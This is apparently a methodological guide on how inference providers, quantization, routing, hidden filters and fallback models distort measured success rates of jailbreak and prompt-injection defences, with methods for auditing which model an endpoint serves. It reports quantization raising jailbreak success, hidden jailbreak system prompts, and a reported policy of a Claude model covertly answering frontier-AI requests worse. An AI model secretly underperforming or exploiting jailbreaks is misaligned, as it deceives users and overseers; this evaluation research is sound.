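Epoch AI ran each of several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, changing only the provider. The models were gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider, retried each failed call up to three times, and counted calls that still failed as wrong answers. OpenRouter paid for the calls made through its service, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

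Scores differed between providers for every model, by more for some models than for others. Small gaps mean little. At an accuracy of about 77%, chance alone could separate two providers by up to about 4 points over four runs. Epoch AI traced several of the differences to specific faults:

- Some providers rejected calls for exceeding a rate limit, especially calls to GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- Some returned empty or unfinished responses before reaching the output limit.
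- SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras stopped responses below the limits they advertised.
- A few calls ran past the ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it reached the output limit.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

The Bedrock fault could mislead someone testing a defence at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The three results would be similar because all the runs had used the same effort level, but the tester might conclude that the defence worked equally well at all three.

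Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers, so its scores reflect both how often an endpoint fails and how well the model answers when it doesn't. That is reasonable for comparing services, but a low score does not necessarily mean that the provider has altered the model. Epoch AI also excluded providers whose output limits were too low for the test, which for gpt-oss-120b meant 32,000 tokens or less. The published comparison therefore omits some of the most restrictive endpoints.

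Providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New models often have bugs at first, which providers fix over the following weeks. This is awkward for testers, who usually want to show that a defence works on the latest models.

#### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

On 4 August 2026 Artificial Analysis launched an index that compares endpoints with a copy of the official weights running on its own hardware. The index first covered GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gives equal weight to three tests: 500 tool-use tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* sets the reference copy at 100% and gives each endpoint a 95% confidence interval that allows for random variation in both the endpoint and the reference.

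The causes of low scores differed between models. On GLM-5.2, low output limits reduced scores the most, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. On gpt-oss-120b, tool calls were a major cause, and some endpoints also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same setting. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Testers therefore can't assume that providers with matching results on one model will also match on another.

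The table compares scores for gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort from 5 August (Artificial Analysis, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*) and late November (Artificial Analysis, *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*). It shows the highest- and lowest-scoring endpoints for each date and some in between.

| Endpoint | August 2026 (version 1.0) | November 2026 (version 1.1) |
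|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% |
| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 98% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% |
| DeepInfra (Turbo) | 84% | Not listed |
| Together AI | Not listed | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% |
| Cloudflare | 70% | Not listed |

Scores rose for eleven of the twelve endpoints scored on both dates, which suggests that the revised test accounts for at least part of the change. Bedrock's place at the top also shows that a finding about a provider can quickly go out of date or depend on the route, since Bedrock was the provider where the reasoning setting had no effect in Epoch AI's test. Amazon or OpenRouter may have fixed the fault since then, or it may affect only requests sent through OpenRouter.

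These comparisons show that endpoints for the same model can differ substantially, but none measured refusals or attack success rates, so they don't show how much a defence result would change. The index tests only ability, and Epoch AI used science questions and a customer-service benchmark. An endpoint that scores 98% might still refuse harmful requests more or less often than the reference.

### Quantization and refusals

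Several studies provide more direct evidence by measuring how quantization affects safety. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct using four methods. AWQ only converts the weights, while AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also train the model further to recover lost quality. The table gives the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat when the additional training used only harmless examples.

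| Method | Original model | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, with sampling changed to weaken refusals | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| AQLM | 0.3% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% |

The AWQ result comes from a stronger attack than the other rows. Chen and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.95 in that test, which lifted the original model's ASR from 0.3% to 29.8%. With 4-bit AWQ, the ASR was 42.4%, about 13 points higher. Comparing 42.4% with the 0.3% in the other rows would greatly exaggerate the effect of AWQ.

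The quantization method affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than the number of bits did. Going from 8 bits to 4 raised ASR by 0.6 to 3.3 points, whereas QLoRA's ASR was more than 20 points above LLM-QAT's at either precision. Some of the damage probably comes from the extra training, since even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. When the training examples included harmful material, the same model's ASR rose to between 65% and 85%.

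A capability benchmark would have shown little of this. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the original Llama model scored 6.65 and the quantized versions in the table between 6.40 and 6.75. An endpoint could therefore do well on an accuracy index while refusing far fewer harmful requests. However, these are two old, small models, and some of the paper's figures differ between the text and the tables, so small differences deserve little weight.

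Studies disagree about whether quantization makes models more or less safe. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) review earlier work in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. Kumar and colleagues found that heavy quantization made models more vulnerable but moderate quantization could make them more resistant to jailbreaks. Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones. Al Hakim and colleagues' own tests, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, found that quantization consistently reduced safety, especially in Korean and Arabic. Dynamic methods, which adjust the rounding to each input, were more stable than static ones, which fix it in advance.

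Belkhiter and colleagues, whose work is also in that review, found that quantization could make a model more resistant to attacks transferred from another model but more vulnerable to attacks aimed at it directly. A plausible reason is that rounding changes details of the original weights that a transferred attack relies on. If so, a quantized endpoint could look safer than the original under a fixed set of attacks and weaker under an adaptive attack.

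If quantization raises the undefended ASR, a defence that stops the same share of attacks as before will lower the ASR by more percentage points. The defence can therefore look more effective at the endpoint where the model is less safe.

### A finding that came from a faulty endpoint

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (NeurIPS 2025), Arun Jose examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often filled it with nonsense phrases and random words, then gave a coherent answer. The problem grew with the difficulty of the question, which suggested that reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour might fail when people needed it most.

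The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 often and found its reasoning readable. He suspected that some of OpenRouter's providers had set the model up badly. In April 2026 he published *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, in which he reran Jose's code using the provider Novita. According to Jose's log, all the requests in his main R1 run had gone to another provider, Targon. Both runs put 100 GPQA Diamond questions to R1 three times each, without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was.

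| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5. The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's endpoint was at fault, because a bad set-up is unlikely to make a model better at chemistry and physics. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Choosing the questions by Targon's worst output exaggerates that gap, but Targon also gave more wrong answers overall.

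Jose called the new evidence "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad inference set-ups had contaminated his results. He wrote that he should have tested the providers' accuracy instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still thought some of the paper's other findings were interesting, including evidence that models make some use of illegible reasoning. The comparison lacks a certain reference point because DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service.

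The two endpoints differed by only 4 points in their share of fully correct answers, which could easily be chance, but enormously in how legible their reasoning was. Targon's endpoint might therefore have passed a quick accuracy check. In a defence test, garbled responses would count as failed attacks, and anyone studying a defence that reads the model's reasoning would have drawn conclusions about Targon's installation of R1 rather than R1 itself.

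### Pinning, precision floors, price and averaging

Every comparison needs pinning, but a pinned endpoint may still not be a faithful copy of the model. All of Jose's requests in the disputed run went to a single provider, and the result was consistent but wrong. The tester also has to pin the exact endpoint, not just the company, because DeepInfra's two endpoints for gpt-oss-120b differed by 13 points in August 2026.

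A pinned endpoint can also change. Suppose a tester had pinned Azure in August 2025, measured the undefended baseline before Microsoft updated vLLM, and run the defended test afterwards. The first run would have used medium reasoning effort and the second high, even though the provider, model name and request were the same. Testers can alternate defended and undefended requests so that any change affects both conditions about equally.

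Some testers set a minimum precision, accepting only endpoints advertised at 8 bits or more, for example. This excludes the most heavily compressed copies, but it would not have separated Targon from Novita, which both appear to have served R1 at 8 bits. In Chen and colleagues' tests, much of the safety loss had already occurred at 8 bits. A minimum can also exclude faithful copies, because some developers publish their models at low precision. Artificial Analysis' reference copy of gpt-oss-120b stores most of its weights in the model's native 4-bit format. Requiring the precision the developer published is a better rule than a fixed minimum, though the advertised precision doesn't show differences in templates, limits or bugs.

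More expensive providers do not reliably serve a better copy of the model. In August 2026 Cloudflare charged the highest blended price for gpt-oss-120b, $0.39 per million tokens, and had the lowest accuracy score. CoreWeave charged the least, $0.04, and scored 98%. In the November figures for 15 endpoints, cost per task and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (about −0.08). Customers who pay more may be buying speed. Cerebras was by far the fastest endpoint and the most expensive per task, but its accuracy score was 92%, against 100% for the cheapest.

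#### Why averaging does not remove the problem

Sending more requests won't necessarily cancel out the differences between providers. It would if a router assigned providers at random, with the same probabilities with and without the defence, but OpenRouter's choice varies with conditions at the time and can also depend on the defence. Li and colleagues describe the providers available for a request as those that support its protocol and accept its length. A defence that adds a long instruction or needs a special setting can therefore rule out some of the providers that served the baseline.

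Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time at provider X and 20% at provider Y, and a defence has no effect at either. During the undefended run, a router sends 80% of requests to X. During the defended run, X is busy and gets only 40%.

| | Share sent to X | Share sent to Y | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44% |
| With the defence | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32% |

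The defence appears to lower the ASR by 12 points. With 100 attacks in each condition, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, and the tester would probably be cautious. With 10,000 attacks it would be about 1.3 points, and the tester would confidently report an effect that does not exist. More requests reduce random error but not the bias. The tester could have caught the mistake by recording which provider answered each request and comparing the two conditions within each provider.

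Unpinned routing also distorts tests that allow repeated attempts, even when the assignment is random. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 10% at X and never succeeds at Y. After ten attempts, the ASR is 65% at X and 0% at Y, an average of about 33%. If a router instead sends each attempt to X or Y at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 5%, and the ASR after ten attempts is 40%. This is higher than the average because nearly every goal gets at least a few attempts at the weaker endpoint. The 40% is useful to a company that deploys its product through an unpinned router, but it measures an attack on the router as a whole, not on the model at either provider.

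Testers who want results for several providers can run the full comparison separately at each one, alternating defended and undefended requests. If the defence's effect is similar at all of them, the choice of provider probably matters little for that model and defence. If the effect differs, reporting it for each provider is more informative than reporting an average, since a customer usually uses only one. Agreement between providers does not prove that any of them serves the published weights correctly, because several may run the same outdated software. Checking this requires a statistical comparison with a trusted copy of the model.

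## How to check which model an endpoint serves

A tester who has a trusted copy of a model can send the same prompts to the copy and to the endpoint, then compare the responses, but looking for exact matches does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to providers of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with settings that make a model always take its most probable token. The responses never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because hardware and serving software round numbers differently, and one changed token changes everything after it. Asking the model what it is does not work either, because the models usually gave their family name and developer but were right about their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

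The comparison therefore has to be statistical. Let P be the distribution of the trusted copy's responses and Q the distribution of the endpoint's. A two-sample test checks whether samples from each could plausibly come from the same distribution (P = Q). The tester fixes the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, which depends on the size of the difference and the number of responses.

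### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this way of checking language-model endpoints. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten responses to each from the trusted copy and from the endpoint, at the same temperature and length limit.
2. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
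3. Calculate the distance between the two samples: the average count for pairs within P, plus the average for pairs within Q, minus twice the average for pairs with one response from each.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the distributions differ.

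Suppose two responses from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two responses from the endpoint agree at 14, and a response from the trusted copy and one from the endpoint agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the endpoint served the same model as the trusted copy, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with 250 responses from each side, the test detected quantization and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Commercial services often return text without token boundaries, so testers have to compare characters, which lowers the power. With characters, the test still always distinguished between models unless both were Llamas, and it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the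 time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and 11 endpoints matched neither. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the real Llama-3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company.

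Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the outcome depended on the prompts. Fireworks' endpoint for Llama-3.1 8B passed on continuing Wikipedia articles but failed on both programming and general instructions.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and answer those requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. They used 100 ordinary user prompts per test and collected 100 responses to each prompt from their own copy of the model.

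The tester uses the trusted copy to score every response. For each token in the response, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the tester records the rank of the token that appeared. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a response made entirely of the most probable tokens scores zero, and less probable tokens raise the score.

The next step is to compute the rank r, the share of the copy's 100 responses that score lower than the endpoint's response. If the endpoint's response scores higher than 83 of them, r is 0.83. Ties are broken at random. If the endpoint serves the same model as the copy, its response is another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's responses. Over many prompts, the ranks should then be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model may produce too many high, low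 or middle ranks.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n ranks are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and give ω² = 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, which looks suspicious but is below the 5% threshold of about 0.44. Four prompts are too few to draw a conclusion.

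Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing, giving each test 100 responses from the endpoint. They varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over those shares. A test that could not detect the altered model would average about 0.05, the false alarm rate.

| Alteration | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
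| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests are good at finding a hidden system prompt that weakens refusals, which would ruin a defence evaluation. But neither reliably finds 8-bit quantization, which was enough to raise a model's attack success rate (ASR) in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

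On commercial endpoints, the rank-based test rejected Nebius's version of Llama-3.2 3B in 96% of trials and Novita's in 99%. It rejected the same model on a different type of graphics processor in only 9%. Model Equality Testing rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in 19%. The service was dropping the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Model Equality Testing rejected the endpoint in only 21% of trials. After a rejection, the tester still has to find out what differs and whether it affects the attacks.

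### Why benchmark scores and mixed traffic hide a substitution

Running a standard benchmark seems a simpler check. Cai and colleagues compared several models with versions of them quantized to FP8, an 8-bit number format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of these models.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 78.2 | 88.4 | 35.6 | 29.6 |
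| Llama-3 70B, FP8 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 35.6 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 62.8 | 65.4 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, FP8 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 15.2 | 20.2 |

The smaller model lost about 5 points on MATH, but most gaps were small, and on GPQA the quantized 70B model scored higher than the original. A benchmark records only whether each answer is right. Quantization usually changes a multiple-choice answer only when two options were nearly tied, and some of those changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model.

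Providers can hide a change further by sending only some requests to another model. If a share ρ of requests goes to a substitute with response distribution R, the endpoint's distribution is

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR

Suppose the advertised model has an ASR of 10%, the substitute has an ASR of 40%, and 20% of requests go to the substitute. The measured ASR is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If substitution happened during only one of the two runs, it would bias the measured defence effect in the same way as uneven routing between providers.

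The error in the ASR is proportional to ρ, the fraction of responses that come from the substitute model, but the distance used in Model Equality Testing is proportional to ρ². With 20% substitution, the ASR is off by a fifth of the difference between the two models' ASRs, while the distance is only a twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution. Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed responses from the original Llama 70B models with responses from 8-bit versions. When 20% of responses came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance.

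#### A test for partial substitution

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual responses that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The tester uses a trusted copy of the model to score how improbable each response is, and counts the responses that score more than three standard deviations above what the copy's own probabilities predict. Before counting, the tester adjusts for the temperature the provider seems to be using. The threshold is set high enough to allow for 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, including different sampling settings and a default system prompt.

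Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies replaced 10% of 200 responses with those of another model. When responses from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, replaced those from Qwen3.8-27B, their test detected the substitution 33% of the time on short responses and 69% on longer ones. It detected a smaller Gemma model 89% of the time on short responses and 100% on longer ones. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints they classed as honest. One deployment of Qwen3.6-27B was almost undetectable on long responses, even when 25% of responses were replaced.

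Mei and colleagues also adapted the two older tests to tolerate the same ordinary configurations, and both then had zero power to detect 10% substitution on short responses. Model Equality Testing had only two responses per prompt in this comparison, but it also had zero power in a separate check on Qwen with ten responses per prompt.

Anyone accusing a provider of fraud needs to allow for those configurations, since they are not evidence of it. A defence tester needs to know about them because they can also change the attack success rate. Comparing the endpoint with one exact configuration is therefore more useful for testing defences, even though it will reject more honest providers.

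#### Log probabilities and trusted hardware

Some providers return token probabilities, which Cai and colleagues consider a stronger signal than text. The probabilities also vary slightly between processors and serving programs, so the tester has to allow for small differences. Trusted hardware would give a firmer guarantee, if the provider offers it, because it produces a cryptographic proof of the software and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, trusted hardware reduced the number of tokens produced per second by about 3%.

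### What a pass does not establish

#### Closed models

The rank-based test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, so they cannot test a closed model. Model Equality Testing needs only responses from a trusted source, which could be the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses official services as the trusted source to check companies that resell access. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) also compare an endpoint with a trusted one. They ask both for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own biases in choosing them. For pairs of models that their method could separate well, they detected substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of requests went to another model. Customers cannot use these comparisons to check a closed model on the developer's own service, because they have no independent copy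 to compare it with.

#### Harmful requests

An endpoint can match the official model on ordinary text and still differ from it under attack. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers of closed and open-weight models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three passed Model Equality Testing on competition mathematics but failed it on two sets of harmful requests. Under one jailbreak method, the official service had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers about 0.67. A tester who had checked a reseller only with mathematics questions would have underestimated how vulnerable the official model was.

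Rare differences are easy to miss. If an endpoint behaves differently on only 1% of prompts, a random set of 25 has a 22% chance of including at least one of them. Tests that compare only short responses can also miss differences. Zhu and colleagues compared at most 30 tokens per response, enough to see whether the model starts to refuse but often too few to reach the harmful part.

An evaluator could also run the attacks on the trusted copy and compare the two attack success rates (ASRs) directly, but this needs many more responses. Telling an ASR of 16% from one of 10% with 80% power takes about 490 attacks on each system.

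#### Missed substitutions and later changes

A test can also miss a substitution on the prompts it does cover. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built six endpoints whose models they knew and ran Model Equality Testing on them. The test passed endpoints with a substituted model 18.67% of the time and rejected endpoints serving the claimed model 4.67% of the time. The researchers also warn that passing once does not show which model will serve later requests.

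### Checks published by model developers

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, publishes tools for checking other companies' endpoints. The first, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model may call tools, then compares the endpoint's tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service.

For Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 responses that ended in a tool call on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster service and 1,703 on Fireworks. All of these calls had the correct format, so a check of format alone would have missed that Fireworks called tools 13% less often than the standard service. Fewer tool calls could lower the attack success rate in a prompt injection test, as could calls lost in parsing.

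The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier came out with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that it first checks that the endpoint enforces the required sampling settings, then runs tests of image reading, visual reasoning, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test produces long answers, which can expose quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot gives reference scores for its own service, including 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 91.0 on the image-reading test OCRBench. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot says it will publish other providers' results on a public leaderboard.

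These tools can find practical faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's tool-call results, and its main advice is to use a version of the model with an updated chat template. But Moonshot competes with the providers it checks, and its tools, like the Endpoint Accuracy Index, do not measure refusals.

### Testing the endpoint before and after the main run

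The most relevant prompts for an equality test are the evaluation's own. A tester can draw 25 attacks and 25 harmless requests, some with the defence in place, and collect ten responses to each from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. Without the defence, the test might miss a fault in how the provider handles system prompts. The settings should match those of the main run, with a temperature above zero and enough tokens to reach the part of the answer that the judge will assess. Testing the attacks and the harmless requests separately keeps one set from diluting a difference in the other.

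Adaptive attacks are created during the main run, so the first check, before the run, can use attacks from the development stage. The second check, after it, can replay a sample of the attacks that the search produced. If the model is too large for the tester to run, the developer's service can be the reference, though it may add filters that are not part of the model itself.

The tester should repeat the original prompts after the main run and compare the new responses with the earlier ones. This comparison needs no reference copy, so it works for closed models too. It can reveal a lasting change but not one that the provider reversed before the repeat.

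Checking many endpoints produces false alarms. If eight endpoints all serve the expected model and each is tested twice at the 5% level, the chance that at least one fails is 56%. At the 1% level, which Gao and colleagues used for their commercial audit, the chance is 15%, but the test is somewhat less likely to detect a different model. If an endpoint fails the first check, the tester should test it again with new responses. If it fails again, the tester should find the cause or change provider before starting the main run. If an endpoint passes before the main run and repeatedly fails afterwards, the results may mix two versions of the model, and the tester should rerun both the defended and undefended conditions.

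## What a closed API adds between the prompt and the model

An equality test can show that a closed service has changed, but not what it consists of. The developer may screen the request, add instructions, pass it to a different model and check the answer before the customer sees it. A closed API may therefore already have defences of its own, and a result reported as "without the defence" means only that the tester's defence was absent.

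### Filters, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed on a bare model, and a tester's defence would stop 30 of those 40. If the provider's filter also stops 30, the baseline attack success rate on its API is 10%, and the defence can lower it by at most 10 points. It has no effect if the 10 attacks that get past the filter are the same 10 that get past the defence. Either way, the tester never learns that the defence would have stopped 30 attacks on the bare model.

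Filters can differ greatly between services even when the model is the same. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, all running one model, with every filter at its strictest setting. The tests used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may have replaced these filters since. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems.

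| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Responses to jailbreak prompts blocked by the output filter, of 123 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |

A tester who added a defence behind the input filter would have 58 jailbreak prompts left to test it on with Platform 1 and 9 with Platform 3. Platform 3 would also have a false refusal rate of 13% before the defence was added. Most of the harmless prompts it blocked were mathematics questions.

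Unit 42 tested the output filters with the input filters switched off. The output filters blocked almost nothing, but the model had refused many of the prompts itself, which left little to block. The number of blocked responses therefore doesn't show whether a filter is weak or just had little to block. The same is true of an output filter that the tester adds.

A developer may also put its own instructions in front of the tester's system prompt. If those instructions already tell the model to distrust commands found in documents, a similar sentence from the tester will make no difference. The same sentence might help on a service without such instructions.

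Some hidden layers make answers worse without refusing. In June 2026 Willison discussed a policy from Anthropic's system card, the document describing a model's tests and safeguards. Under this policy, Claude Fable 5 would identify requests about developing frontier language models and answer them less effectively without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test on that subject could have recorded deliberately weakened answers before the change and Opus 4.8's answers after it, all under the name Fable 5.

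Closed services may also withhold the model's reasoning. Fable 5 returns its reasoning only as a summary or not at all, according to longform.social, a secondary source. A tester therefore cannot evaluate a defence that searches the full reasoning for signs of an attack. Searching the summary would test a different defence, because the summary may omit the sentence that reveals the attack. The developer can still monitor the full reasoning and block the answer, which the tester may mistake for a refusal by the model.

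### Refusals by the service and fallback to another model

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, six Claude models, including Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1, have safety classifiers (filters trained to recognise certain kinds of content) that can decline a request. The refusal arrives as a normal response, with one field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping and another naming the policy area, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Customers can name a second model in the request, and the API sends the request there if a classifier declines it. In Anthropic's example, Opus 4.8 is the fallback for Fable 5.

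Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, recorded how often this happened during ordinary work. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each at three levels of restriction on the agent's permissions, for a total of 801 trials per agent. The tasks were not attacks, though some involved security or biology. One agent used Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback:

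| Which model answered | Share of the 801 trials |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 only | 72.4% |
| Both models | 14.7% |
| Opus 4.8 only | 12.9% |

Opus 4.8 therefore took part in 27.6% of trials, and it answered 29.9% of all requests. Anthropic had reported a fallback in 20.9% of trials on this benchmark. A tester who did not record which model answered would credit Fable 5 with results that partly came from Opus 4.8. A set of jailbreaks would probably trigger the classifiers more often than these tasks did, because its requests are harmful.

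A defence that adds a warning to the prompt may set off the classifier and so send more requests to the fallback model. If that model resists the attacks better, the attack success rate (ASR) falls. Unlike a drop that occurs because a router happened to switch providers between runs, this one is caused by the defence, so an operator who installed it would also see fewer successful attacks. But the warning has not made Fable 5 any harder to attack, and the benefit could disappear if Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

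Davidovich and colleagues checked whether restricting an agent's permissions led providers to refuse or interrupt more requests, since an agent that keeps trying blocked actions might look suspicious. Excluding fallbacks, they found 98 trials in which a provider refused or interrupted a request, across five of the 12 agents. There were 28 such trials with no restrictions, 41 with light ones and 29 with the strictest, so the number did not rise steadily as restrictions tightened. The subject of the task mattered more, as all 98 trials came from 16 of the 89 tasks.

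The program that calls the model also affected the outcome. OpenAI flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk in 43 trials. The agent program, Codex, reconnected and tried again, and 25 of those trials ran to completion. The flags were partly random, since OpenAI stopped some attempts at a task and let identical ones through. On the Claude models, every refusal ended the trial. In an attack test, automatic retries like those in Codex would give the attacker extra, uncounted attempts on one model.

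### When one attack affects the next

OpenAI says its additional cybersecurity and biology checks can depend on recent account activity as well as the request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* adds that the company blocks the responsible user's identifier after a high-confidence policy violation and cannot currently unblock it. Most attack tests assume that one request does not affect the response to the next, which may be false on such a service.

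Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks without a defence, and 40 succeed. The tester then adds a useless defence and sends the same attacks again, but OpenAI blocks the tester's identifier halfway through, so only about 20 succeed. If the test program counts the blocked requests as failed attacks, the defence appears to lower the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points.

Alternating defended and undefended requests spreads the effect of the block over both conditions, but the tester still loses half the data. Continuing under new identifiers would evade the safeguard and might break the provider's terms. Agreeing the test with the provider beforehand is better.

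### One model reached through several services

How testers access a closed model matters even when the model's name is the same. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the API and Codex have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says its apps switch models by default when they flag a message, although users can turn this off. According to AWS, Bedrock customers resend a refused Fable 5 request to another model themselves. The same jailbreak may therefore be refused through one route and answered by a second model through another.

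Ordinary answers may also differ depending on the service used to reach the model. In an online discussion in 2026, one user reported that Claude answered a test prompt correctly every time on Bedrock, but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's own API. Another tried the prompt on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter, which passed the requests to Anthropic, and got answers containing stray fragments of text. Requests sent directly to Anthropic did not have this problem. Participants suspected differences in hardware, but nobody established the cause.

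These anecdotes cover only one prompt and do not concern refusals, but they are still a good reason to send the defended and undefended requests by the same route.

### Settings that testers cannot match

A tester can set the same temperature on every open-weight model, but a closed service may fix the temperature or restrict its range. Two models' outputs can also vary by different amounts at the same temperature, because its effect depends on the gaps between each model's token scores. Certain filters need token probabilities, which only some services return.

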